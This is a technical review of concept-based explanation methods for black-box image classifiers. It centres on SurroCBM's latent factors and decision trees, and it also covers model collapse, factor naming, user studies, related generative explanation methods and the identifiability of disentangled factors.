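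The published scores show that training did not end in such a collapse. It starts from a surrogate that already works and may stop long before one. Pan and colleagues also call the generated images "additional data", which suggests that they may keep the original images in the training, although the formula for the second phase contains only generated ones. The implementation most likely treats each generated image as fixed data, so no gradient passes through the image and the decoder learns only by reconstructing images it generated itself.

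### Generative models trained on their own output

Researchers have closely studied generative models that train on their own output or that of earlier models, because more and more of the text and images on the web are generated. Such models can gradually lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) distinguishes between replacing the previous training data with each round's output and letting the output accumulate alongside the original data.

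In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the training data with adding to it, using VAEs trained on photographs of faces. When each model trained only on images from the previous one, the error on real faces rose quickly, and eventually all the generated faces looked alike. When the generated images were added to the real ones, the error rose much more slowly. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. A surrogate for a classifier that detects glasses would then be missing the feature the classifier detects.

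Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a VAE on 500 real handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. Without any selection, the images deteriorated severely. They improved when a verifier, a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, chose the most realistic 10% in each round. The best retrained model reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a VAE trained on all 60,000 real digits. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. However, that verifier was itself trained on 60,000 real digits, and weaker verifiers gave smaller gains or made the images worse. Yi and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that repeated rounds move the model towards whatever the verifier accepts as correct, including its errors.

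The black-box classifier in SurroCBM is also an outside source of information, but it cannot serve as this kind of verifier because it only labels a number as odd or even and does not check whether the image looks like a number. Its labels can correct the trees and the encoder while the images get worse.

Real data help because they keep restoring information that the model has lost. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes this for a model that estimates only the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. In each round, the model adds a batch of new data to everything it has collected so far and fits itself again, without knowing which data are real. If any fixed share of every batch is real, however small, the estimates converge to the truth. To halve the squared error, the collection must grow 32-fold if 10% of each batch is real,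 and about 10¹⁵-fold if 1% is. If no new real data arrive but the original data stay in the collection, the error in the mean never vanishes, but it also never exceeds twice its starting value. Experiments with an image generator on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, except that with little real data the improvement eventually stopped.

Other results are less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites the same line of work as evidence that mixing in real data doesn't prevent collapse. The results conflict partly because definitions of collapse differ. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays bounded, even if it never improves.

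SurroCBM's published formula is closest to the case where generated data replace the original data, because the formula includes no original images and the algorithm uses each generated image once. The comparison is imperfect because SurroCBM keeps adjusting one model instead of training a new one each round, and a short second phase may do little damage. Keeping the original images in every batch would bring SurroCBM closer to the safer case, but they would not count as the fresh real data in Turgeman and Tirer's convergence result, because they are the same each time.

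Freezing the decoder during the second phase would be a simpler safeguard. The images could not deteriorate, the missing classifier gradient would no longer matter, and training could not reach the solution with a single grey image. Cemgil and colleagues tested a version of their method that trains only the encoder, using only generated images. Accuracy under attack rose from 5.8% to 72.8%, and the FID stayed at 12.44, whereas training both parts together raised it to 15.46. Freezing the decoder would lose little, because generated images contain no new information about what real images look like.

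Pan and colleagues did not measure image quality after the second phase. The higher scores suggest that the encoder and trees improved, but they provide little evidence about the decoder, because real images reach the trees without passing through it. Pan and colleagues also don't state whether they named the concepts using latent traversals from before or after this phase.

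## Reading an explanation from the latent concepts

After training, the surrogate for the equality task consists of an encoder, a mask that is 1 for only two latent factors, and a small tree. Someone who wants to know why the classifier called 155 "equal" still has to find out what those two factors mean.

### Naming the factors

Pan and colleagues name the factors from latent traversals. Along *z*₁, the right digit changes from 0 to 5 and then to 1, so they name this factor D3. They chose the name D2 for *z*₅ in the same way.

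A traversal can mislead if it covers the wrong range. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) found that some VAE factors had a standard deviation far below 1, so the usual range of −3 to 3 would go well beyond the codes of real images. It therefore set each factor's range from the values in a batch of 128 images. Some factors changed nothing meaningful, and two factors could encode the same property. A property can also be spread over several factors, as *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) notes for age and hair colour, so no single traversal shows all of it.

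A single traversal also shows a factor's effect on only one starting image. *LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses multimodal models, which read both images and text, to describe traversals. The prompt includes two rows with different settings of the other factors and states that both show the same pattern of change. For a VAE trained with a total correlation penalty on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, the score for overlap between GPT-4o's descriptions and those of three human annotators rose from 29.8 to 49.1 out of 100 with the full method, but only to 31.7 without the statement about the shared pattern. A person naming factors can likewise compare several rows before choosing a name.

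Pan and Zhao, who co-wrote the SurroCBM paper, also worked on an earlier study, *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It found that when a factor changed several properties at once, GPT-4-vision typically named only one of them. The model also tended to mistake other changes for changes of colour. Both models are now several generations old, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

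### The mask as a global explanation

The trained mask keeps one factor for the left-digit task, one for parity, two for equality (*z*₁ and *z*₅) and three for the sum. In each case, the number of factors matches the number of digits the rule depends on.

The mask lists the concepts but doesn't show how the surrogate combines them. A classifier that tested whether D2 is larger than D3 would have the same column as the equality classifier, and only the tree would show the difference.

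### The equality task on a plane

With only two factors, one can draw the surrogate's answer for every combination of values. Pan and colleagues plot *z*₁ horizontally and *z*₅ vertically, both from −3 to 3, and place the decoded images at the matching points. They then draw the tree's straight decision boundaries over the images. The tree has eight decision nodes, in four layers, and nine leaves. Each leaf covers an area bounded by at most four of these lines and the edges of the plot.

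The tree predicts "equal" in three zones, where the last two digits are 00, 55 or 11. The 55 zone is in the centre and the other two are in opposite corners, because 5 comes between 0 and 1 on both axes.

If the encoder again gives an image of 155 the values *z*₁ = 0.1 for D3 and *z*₅ = 0.2 for D2, the local explanation consists of these two values and up to four tests on the path to a leaf for "equal". The numbers mean little until the reader finds the point on the plane and sees that both digits there are 5s. Tran and colleagues aim for explanations that need no such lookup. For example, they explain a letter E by saying that it has a bottom stroke (otherwise it would be an F), a middle stroke (otherwise a C) and no right stroke (otherwise a B).

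In the centre of the plane, the learned tree covers the 55 case with two "equal" areas instead of one. Pan and colleagues attribute this flaw to inconsistent initialisation and leave it to future work on soft decision trees. Their explanation is plausible because such a tree starts from random weights and adjusts all its nodes at once. If two leaves each start out covering some of the 55 images, both can learn to predict "equal", and merging them would not improve fidelity. The penalty on tree complexity should favour merging them, but it was evidently too weak here.

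As a result, two images of 155 in slightly different handwriting can follow different paths and get different explanations for the same answer. The surrogate will also misclassify images that fall in any gap between the two areas.

The centre of the plot matters more than its size suggests, so a reader should not judge how often a rule applies by the area it covers. If the factors followed the standard normal prior exactly and the three digits were equally common, 5 would occupy only the range from −0.43 to 0.43 on each axis. The 55 square would then cover about 2% of the plot but contain 11% of the images. Real codes probably cluster around each digit, so the square may be larger.

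### Digits on a continuous axis

A latent factor in SurroCBM is a continuous number, which suits stroke thickness or slant but causes several difficulties when the factor has to represent a category, such as which digit is shown.

The order of the digits along *z*₁ is arbitrary. Raising *z*₁ turns a 0 into a 5 and then a 5 into a 1, so a higher *z*₁ has no meaning of its own. Values between two digits decode to shapes that may be neither. Separating the 5 from the other digits also takes two thresholds, one on each side, while the 0 and the 1 take only one each.

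The order of the digits also affects the size of the tree. With 0, 5, 1, both odd digits are on the same side, so one threshold is enough to determine parity. The tree would need two thresholds if the order were 5, 0, 1. The parity classifier may have helped produce the first order, because a simpler tree lowers the loss.

More categories would make the factor harder to name. If ten equally common digits shared one axis under the standard normal prior, the digits nearest the centre would each occupy a range about 0.25 wide. A traversal from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.6, as in the study with GPT-4-vision, would skip some of these digits.

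A discrete factor avoids these problems. In *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations*, Dupont (2018) trained a VAE with discrete and continuous factors, without labels. On handwritten digits, the discrete factor represented the type of digit, and continuous factors represented slant, width and stroke thickness.

On-off concepts are another option, but they have to include position. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that learns on-off concepts without labels. When it learned to add two handwritten digits, its ten concepts matched the ten digits, and the images that most strongly activated the concept for 9 contained two 9s. These concepts work for addition, where order doesn't matter. But in the three-digit images, 155 and 151 contain only 1s and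 5s, so they would turn on the same concepts even though only 155 has equal last digits. The equality task would need a separate concept for each digit in each position.

### Slanted splits and the sum task

A node that tests one factor is easy to put into words. If 1s begin at 0.75 on the *z*₁ axis, "*z*₁ > 0.75" means that the right digit is a 1. A node that tests "*z*₅ − *z*₁ > −0.75" compares positions on two axes, so its meaning depends on how the digits are arranged on both. If the order on one axis were reversed, the same comparison would require the sum of the factors instead of their difference. Ordinary traversals don't help much with such a node because they vary only one factor at a time, whereas a reader needs to see the full plane of images.

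With the three factors of the sum task, each boundary becomes a plane through a cube, which is much harder to show on a page. The tree also grows:

| Task | Concepts | Layers | Decision nodes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-digit | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Parity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Equality | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 27 | 28 |

(Pan and colleagues report the first three columns of figures. The number of leaves follows because every decision node has two branches.)

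The sum tree has 28 leaves for 27 possible numbers, or about one leaf per number. A reader could follow five tests for a single image, but would struggle to recognise addition in the whole tree. Even with this many leaves, the surrogate gets more than a quarter of the sums wrong.

Much of this complexity comes from the continuous axes. Suppose each position had three switches, one per digit, with exactly one on. A node could then weight the switches for 0, 1 and 5 by 0, 1 and 5 and add them up across all three positions. This total would be the sum of the digits, and nine thresholds on it would separate the ten possible answers. The tree would have nine nodes instead of 27, and each would have a plain meaning, such as "the sum is more than 7".

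### Reusing the concepts for a new classifier

Naming the factors takes human effort, so it helps to reuse the names for other classifiers. For a new classifier, Pan and colleagues freeze everything trained so far and add only a new mask column, which has six entries here, and a new tree. The reconstruction error and the total correlation don't depend on either addition, so only fidelity, the sparsity of the column and the complexity of the tree matter in training. The training images can come from the data set or the decoder.

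Six factors have only 63 non-empty subsets, so one could also fit a tree to each subset and compare the results. That would avoid training the mask by gradient descent.

Pan and colleagues tested reuse on two unseen tasks. The surrogate scored 92.01% on one, with one concept and two nodes, and 67.02% on the other, with three concepts and nine nodes. The text does not define either task, which makes the scores hard to judge. If the second task has ten classes, 67% is far above chance. If it has two classes in a ratio of two to one, as parity does, a constant guess would do about as well. (The results table labels the first task *f*₄, which the text uses for the sum.)

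Reuse fails when the new classifier depends on information the frozen encoder leaves out. If two images have the same six factor values but the classifier labels them differently, no mask column or tree can reproduce both labels. For example, if the factors carry no information about a small mark present in 30% of images, a surrogate for a classifier that detects the mark can reach at most 70% fidelity. An image containing a 7 would cause a different problem, because the encoder was trained only on 0s, 1s and 5s.

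Low fidelity alone does not show that information is missing, because the tree may be too small. Training a larger network on all six factors would help check this. If the network copies the classifier well, a bigger tree or a different mask column should help. If it also fails, the encoder probably needs retraining, and then someone has to check all the names again.

### Whether people can name and use the factors

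Pan and colleagues named the factors themselves and did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether other people would choose the same names or learn anything about the classifiers from them. Being able to name a factor is weak evidence that it has a clear meaning. *Extracting Features from Ratings* (2011) warns that people with enough time can find a fitting label for almost any dimension in hindsight, and that their labels differ. Even broad judgements vary between people. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), 432 people judged whether dimensions used by vision models captured meaning, appearance, both or neither. The reliability of their majority judgements was only 0.43 for dimensions of meaning and 0.49 for those of appearance, where 1 would be perfect.

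Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could use latent factors. Participants saw a handwritten digit and a target image, and moved one control per factor until the two images matched closely enough. They could skip a target after 45 seconds of trying. Fifteen people worked with each model:

| Model with five factors | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
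|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN, a GAN with a discrete factor | 51% | 5.7 |
| VAE with a total correlation penalty | 62% | 5.0 |
| The same, trained with some digit labels and a discrete digit factor | 73% | 3.4 |

The scores for the hardest models are probably too high, because Ross and colleagues excluded people who matched no targets at all.

The model with only a total correlation penalty is the closest to SurroCBM. In a smaller study, students labelled its factors while thinking aloud. For one factor they wrote "3-5-6", "3-5-blob" and "add bottom left", which resembles how *z*₁ runs through 0, 5 and 1. For the discrete factor in the last model they wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". SurroCBM has an advantage over the model without labels because the classifiers' outputs guide its factors, and the left-digit classifier in effect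 provides labels for D1.

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler test, in which people looked at traversals or example images and judged whether a factor's value was low, medium or high. The test didn't clearly separate models with known, meaningful factors from plain autoencoders. Some participants said they had matched the pictures by eye without working out what the factor meant. In traversals of simple shapes, people almost always recognised vertical movement but had trouble recognising horizontal movement, because the images were also laid out in a horizontal row. A neat traversal is therefore limited evidence that a reader understands the factor.

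Other studies have found that people agree more often on some learned concepts than on others:

- In *Explaining in Style* (2021), which trains a GAN to explain a classifier of perceived age, every participant used the word "glasses" for the factor ranked first.
- De Santis and colleagues asked 72 people to find the image that did not belong to a concept, choose one that did, and name the concept. People were up to 25% more accurate at finding the intruder than with an earlier method, and their names were more alike. They saw sets of real images rather than traversals.
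- *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) showed people word clouds for discrete concepts from a model that classifies film reviews. Agreement between annotators was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for concepts found by clustering.

Finding out what a classifier relies on is harder than agreeing on a name. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to judge whether each of five attributes was relevant to a classifier. The classifier distinguished two kinds of invented animal by the position of their legs, but it also relied on colour and, to a lesser extent, on the shape of their blocks.

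People who saw only a grid of images sorted by the classifier's output were right 80.8% of the time. Those who saw concepts extracted from the network's activations were right 32.2% of the time, worse than guessing. These concepts were shown as highlighted regions, which can't separate an animal's colour from its shape, so the result doesn't apply directly to latent factors. A third group saw rows of generated images in which the classifier's output gradually changed, which are more like traversals. They were right 84.5% of the time. This was not a statistically significant difference from the plain grid, but the rows did help people notice the role of colour.

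The rows also misled some participants. The background colour changed slightly along the rows, even though it was irrelevant to the classifier. Of the 21 people who said they noticed the change, 12 concluded that the background mattered. A traversal of *z*₁ that also thickened the strokes a little could cause the same mistake.

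## Stronger image generators and access by queries alone

Pan and colleagues tested SurroCBM only on small grey images of digits, for which six latent factors and a simple decoder are enough. Photographs are harder for a VAE because its output tends to be blurry. When the loss is squared error, the decoder minimizes it by averaging over the possible images. If a thin line could be in either of two adjacent positions and the code doesn't specify which, a faint line in both gives a lower expected error than a sharp line in one. Blur does little harm to a thick digit, but it could erase a small lesion from a picture of a retina, and the generated images could then not be used to show the lesion or to query the classifier about it.

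GANs and diffusion models produce sharper images, but most explanation methods that use them either need more access to the classifier than SurroCBM does or have no surrogate predictor.

### Generators trained around one classifier

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) trains a GAN that takes an image and a target value for the classifier's output. The GAN produces a series of versions of the image in which the probability of a class gradually rises. The training compares the classifier's output on each version with the target, so it needs the classifier's gradients but not its activations. *Explaining in Style* objects that such methods change every relevant property at once. If a face gains glasses, wrinkles and grey hair together, the series doesn't show which of them affected the output of an age classifier.

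StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style*, separates these changes. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN whose layers are controlled by long lists of numbers called style coordinates, many of which affect a single visible property. An encoder turns the image into a code, and the generator receives this code together with the classifier's output for the image. The loss also penalises any difference between the classifier's output on the rebuilt image and its output on the original. This penalty again requires gradients. A search then finds the coordinates that matter:

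1. Take images that the classifier does not assign to the target class. Raise and lower each style coordinate in each image, and record how the classifier's score for the target class changes.
2. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
3. Set aside the images on which that change had a large effect, and repeat the search on the rest.

*Explaining in Style* reports how often changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classifier's answer, over 1,000 images per classifier:

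| Classifier | Ordinary StyleGAN2 | Trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The ordinary generator produced only healthy retinas, so none of its images could reverse the classifier's answer. A generator that produces sharp images can therefore still miss the features the classifier responds to if it is trained without the classifier. For faces, training without the classifier made almost no difference, probably because age and gender affect large parts of the picture. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten coordinates were rarely enough to reverse the answer, but forty did so in 94% of images.

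People could also tell the coordinates apart. After seeing animated examples of two coordinates, they matched a new example to the right coordinate in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the classifier.

In *GLANCE*, Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) connect the generator to the inside of the classifier, which they split into a feature extractor and a final linear layer. A StyleGAN2 generator learns to rebuild each image from its extracted features, with a little noise added to them. Kori and colleagues call this model a twin surrogate and write that its images contain only the features the classifier treats as important. This claim is too strong, because the extracted features can include information that the final layer ignores, and a GAN also learns to fill in plausible details.

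Part of the latent code learns to match labelled properties, such as the thickness of a digit's strokes. To see how the factors interact, Kori and colleagues change one factor, generate the new image, pass it through the feature extractor again and record which other factors changed. The result is a graph of factors connected by arrows. To explain a single image, they fit a linear model to its factors, as LIME does with patches of an image.

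The tests of GLANCE used Morpho-MNIST, a version of the digit data with measured properties such as thickness, and a gender classifier for faces of 128 by 128 pixels. GLANCE's faithfulness score was 0.97, compared with 0.92 for the best of four earlier methods and 0.22 for LIME. The score is the rescaled mutual information between the latent factors and the explanation. Swapping "thickness" and "slant" in every explanation wouldn't change the score, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation identifies the right factor.

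### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To explain a classifier, one can add noise to a real image and steer the removal towards a different class. The result is a counterfactual, an altered version of the image that the classifier labels differently. The steering usually needs the classifier's gradients at many steps, and ordinary classifiers work poorly on noisy images.

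Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, avoid both problems with a method called DiDAE. A large pretrained model such as CLIP, which links images with text, turns an image into an embedding *z*, a list of numbers describing its content. Bender and Morik fit a linear probe, a weighted sum *w*ᵀ*z*, to the classifier's outputs. They then move the embedding along a chosen direction *v* until the probe's score has the opposite sign:

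$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^{T}z}{w^{T}v}\,v$$

A diffusion decoder turns *z*′ back into an image. The directions come either from labelled attributes or from decomposing the embeddings without labels.

Suppose the score is 1.5 and each unit along *v* raises it by 0.5. The formula moves the embedding back 6 units, which gives a score of −1.5. If each unit raised the score by only 0.05, the move would be 60 units. The method therefore makes its largest edits along the directions that the classifier uses least, and these edits are the most likely to produce unrealistic embeddings. Bender and Morik mention that some edits leave the range their decoder can handle.

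The probe is a surrogate, and fitting it requires only the classifier's outputs. But it can copy the equality classifier only if the embedding already has a direction that encodes whether two digits match.

In one test, the classifier had learned to recognise blond hair from images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Hair colour and gender went together in 98% of these training images. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it changed the answer of both the classifier and a second network trained to copy it, which excludes most changes that fool only one network. DiDAE succeeded in 42% of cases, at about 12 images per second. SCE, an earlier gradient-based method, succeeded in 92% but took about 50 seconds per image. SCE's success rate on these faces was more than twice DiDAE's, although Bender and Morik describe it as slightly better.

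Copying the classifier probably explains little of this gap. When the classifier was itself a linear probe, so that no copy was needed, DiDAE's success rate was still only 49%. Bender and Morik suspect that the decoder loses detail.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) builds the concepts into the generator. Its method, C-VCE, places a concept bottleneck in the middle of the network that removes noise. The bottleneck learns from CelebA's attribute labels to predict concepts such as "smiling". When a user switches on a concept, it guides how the network removes noise. A mask limits the edit to the parts of the image that affect the concept most. The paper is inconsistent about whether the gradients for this mask come from the built-in classifier or a separate one.

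For smiles, C-VCE changed a separate test classifier's answer 97.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for an earlier diffusion method. C-VCE made smaller edits, with an average pixel change of 0.0156 versus 0.0227, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images versus 3.8% for the earlier method.

The two methods differed much more when adding beards to women. The earlier method changed the test classifier's answer in 75% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%, because bearded women are rare in CelebA and C-VCE's generator mostly left the faces unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues present this as faithfulness to the data. It would be a drawback for someone auditing a separate classifier, because rare combinations would reveal whether the classifier relies on gender instead of the beard. C-VCE's bottleneck also learns from human labels rather than copying an existing classifier.

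### Pretrained generators without the original images

All the methods so far train at least part of their generator on suitable images. Using a pretrained text-to-image model removes this requirement. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses one called FLUX, leaves its weights unchanged, and searches for text inputs that make it generate what each channel of the classifier's features responds to.

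A single visual property usually activates several channels, so ProDG first rotates the feature space. Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 4 at one point in an image. This pair has length 5, so the second channel has a "purity" of 4/5 = 0.8. A suitable rotation turns the pair into 0 and 5, which raises the purity to 1. Rotating the weights of the classifier's final layer in the same way leaves every class score unchanged. Training alternates between improving the rotation and improving the text inputs.

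Borycki and colleagues report that accuracy stays the same, for example at 80.8% for one network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The rotation guarantees this result, so it doesn't test whether the generated pictures show what the channels detect. The search also starts from class names and penalises moving far from them, so the pictures may show what a class usually looks like more than what a channel responds to.

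In a user study on ImageNet, participants had to distinguish explanations based on the most strongly activated classes from explanations based on random classes. They were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% and 59% with two methods that take their examples from real photographs. ProDG needs no photographs, but it needs the classifier's feature maps and final-layer weights, which someone with only query access doesn't have. Specialised fields such as medicine would need a different generator if FLUX, the one ProDG uses, can't produce their images.

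Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, need only the class probabilities. Their search for a description of one class repeats four steps:

1. FLUX draws an image from a short description, at first "a picture of a random object".
2. The classifier returns the probability of the target class.
3. A fixed table turns this number, and its change from earlier rounds, into an instruction in words, such as to keep going with small adjustments.
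4. One language model suggests how to improve the description, and another rewrites it.

UNBOX also tests each word of the successful descriptions by drawing an image from that word alone, and it keeps the five words that give the highest probabilities. The search for one class takes at most 1,000 rounds, so it needs far fewer queries than the 20 million in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' digit experiment. But each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so one class can take up to four hours.

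Carnemolla and colleagues compared the five words with the true class names for 30 ImageNet classes. For a convolutional network, the similarity was 0.64, while two methods that use the network's internals and a set of photographs scored 0.60 and 0.77. For a vision transformer, the similarity was 0.49, and the other two methods scored 0.40 and 0.27.

These scores are hard to interpret because a classifier may not use the properties that define a class. For example, the words for "snorkel" referred to water, waves and marine animals more than to the snorkel. Carnemolla and colleagues note that a low score may result from a bias in the classifier rather than a failed search. If so, a high score is not clear evidence of a good explanation either.

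A retraining test provides better evidence. In the Waterbirds data set, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. UNBOX found the words "water" and "branch", and Carnemolla and colleagues used such words to find training images that go against the pattern. They then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. Unlike the search for words, the retraining needs the original images.

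UNBOX works poorly when the classifier relies on textures or shapes that are hard to put into words. It failed on howler monkeys, which often appear against dense leaves in ImageNet. UNBOX also looks for descriptions that are enough to produce an answer rather than the rule behind it. For the equality classifier, it might stop at "the number 155" without finding that the last two digits have to match.

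### Removing concepts from real photographs

Someone who has real images can test concepts without generating whole new pictures. In *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026), a language model that can read images lists the concepts in a photograph, such as "beak" and "feathers". A second model outlines each concept, and a third erases it and fills the gap to match the surroundings. A concept's importance is how much the classifier's confidence falls when that concept is erased. An image with five concepts therefore takes six queries, one for the original and one for each erased concept.

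Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that uses the classifier's activations, on 15,380 images of objects, parts and materials. For one network, erasing the most important concept in each image reduced the classifier's confidence by an average of 93.9% with OCCAM and 84.1% with CE-FAM. These large drops are less informative than they seem, because the list of concepts can include the object itself, and a classifier should lose confidence when the object it recognizes is erased. In one of their examples, the most important concepts for the class "macaw" were "parrot", "macaw" and other names for the whole bird, while "beak" and "eye" had little effect.

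OCCAM also stores all its measurements in a knowledge graph, from which a language model writes a report on each class. Thirty people rated these reports 4.70 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.55 for reports written from plain summaries. The test covered only five classes.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets the user name the concept. A vision-language model finds the 50 images that best match it and locates the matching patches, which the method blurs or covers. The concept's importance is the average change in the classifier's output, divided by the standard deviation so that inconsistent results count for less. The method also works for models that are not classifiers. For example, covering a tie made nine of ten captioning models less likely to describe the person as male.

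Tokas and colleagues reject surrogates because a concept bottleneck trained to copy a black box may not copy it faithfully. They compared their method, Hide and Seek, with such a surrogate and with TCAV, which measures concepts from the classifier's activations. They produced a reference ranking by blacking out each concept and measuring the change in the classifier's output. Existing annotations showed where the concepts were in CelebA's faces, and a segmentation model located them in a second set of photographs, of everyday scenes. On CelebA, Hide and Seek's rank correlation with the reference was between 0.42 and 0.62 for three classifiers, while the surrogate reached at most 0.29 and TCAV at most 0.32. The advantage was smaller on the everyday scenes, where Hide and Seek reached 0.26 to 0.34 and the other two methods at most 0.21. Hide and Seek and the reference both hide parts of the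 image, which could favour Hide and Seek in this comparison. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a further experiment to address it.

Removal works only for concepts that occupy a particular place in the image, so it can't be used for lighting, for example. It also shows only what happens when something is absent. Erasing the middle digit of 155 leaves a 1 and a 5 with a gap between them, and the equality classifier's output for that image reveals little about whether it compares the last two digits. SurroCBM's decoder can instead change the middle 5 to a 1, which produces another valid number, 115.

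### Which methods still train a copy

Progressive exaggeration, StylEx, ProDG, UNBOX, OCCAM and Hide and Seek examine the classifier directly instead of training a model to mimic its answers. Their explanations therefore can't reflect behaviour found only in a copy. But these methods have no fidelity score and no rule for how concepts combine, and they need new queries to explain a new image. C-VCE trains a classifier of its own, but not as a copy. GLANCE reproduces images from the classifier's features and fits a small predictor separately for each image.

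Of these methods, only DiDAE, like SurroCBM, uses the classifier's outputs to fit one predictor for all images. But DiDAE's predictor is a probe that weighs the whole embedding, while SurroCBM's trees are meant to use only a few named concepts.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Images needed | Source of concepts | Predictive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurroCBM | Answers, in principle | Unlabelled images | Latent factors that people name | Yes, one tree per task |
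| Progressive exaggeration | Outputs and gradients | Training images | None, because all relevant properties change together | No |
| StylEx | Outputs and gradients | Unlabelled images | Style coordinates of a GAN | No |
| GLANCE | Internal features | Images with some labelled properties | Latent factors, some matched to labels | Only a linear model for each image |
| DiDAE | Outputs | Images, with attribute labels optional | Directions in a pretrained model's embedding | Yes, a linear probe |
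| C-VCE | Uses its own built-in classifier | Images with concept labels | Labelled attributes | No |
| ProDG | Feature maps and final-layer weights | None | Rotated feature channels, shown as generated images | No |
| UNBOX | Class probabilities | None | Words proposed by language models | No |
| OCCAM | Class scores | Unlabelled real images | Objects and parts named by a language model | No |
| Hide and Seek | Outputs | Unlabelled real images | The user | No |

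## Whether the latent factors are the classifier's concepts

Pan and colleagues use one factor for the middle digit and one for the right digit to explain the equality classifier. The explanation is correct only if each factor represents one digit and the classifier relies on those two digits. Good reconstructions and high fidelity don't guarantee either condition.

### What unlabelled images leave open

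Suppose a VAE has learned *z*₁ for the right digit and *z*₅ for the middle digit, and that the two are independent and follow the standard normal prior. Now replace them with

$$u = \frac{z_5 + z_1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_5 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This rotates the plane of the two factors by 45 degrees. Rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of two independent standard normal variables, so *u* and *v* are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities. The VAE's loss also stays the same if the encoder is equally uncertain about both factors.

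However, the factors lose their meaning. With the invented values used earlier (a 0 near −1.5, a 5 near 0 and a 1 near 1.5), raising *u* while *v* stays at 0 changes the last two digits from 00 to 55 to 11, and raising *v* while *u* stays at 0 changes them from 01 to 55 to 10.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. For any two or more independent factors, infinitely many transformations make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged. Both sets of factors can generate the same distribution of images, so a method trained only on images cannot distinguish them. Separating the factors without labels is therefore impossible in general, and can work only if the method's built-in assumptions happen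 to suit the data.

One such assumption is that the factors mix linearly. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) applies a classical result that, in this case, independence is enough to recover the factors if at most one of them is normally distributed. If the codes for each digit formed three tight, evenly spaced clusters, *u* and *v* would have a total correlation of about 1.2 bits, so SurroCBM would penalise the rotation. But the VAE also penalises departures from the normal prior, and total correlation cannot reveal a rotation of normal factors.

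Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six kinds of VAE, two of which penalise total correlation, as SurroCBM does. They scored how well each model separated the known factors of the data. Method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the factors. Pan and colleagues show the factors of one trained model and do not report how often other seeds produce the same ones.

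### The classifiers' answers as labels

SurroCBM does have a kind of label, because the classifiers' outputs help shape the factors. If the mask allows the parity task only one factor, that factor has to separate a 0 on the right from a 1 or a 5, but it need not separate 1 from 5, since both are odd. The right digit carries 1.58 bits of information and its parity carries 0.92, so parity leaves 0.67 bits undetermined. The decoder needs the difference between 1 and 5 to draw the image, but another factor could encode it together with slant.

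The equality and sum tasks also reward the surrogate for encoding whether the right digit is 1 or 5. When the middle digit is 1, changing the right digit from 1 to 5 changes the equality label and increases the sum by 4. Encoding this difference in the factor that already represents parity avoids using an extra factor.

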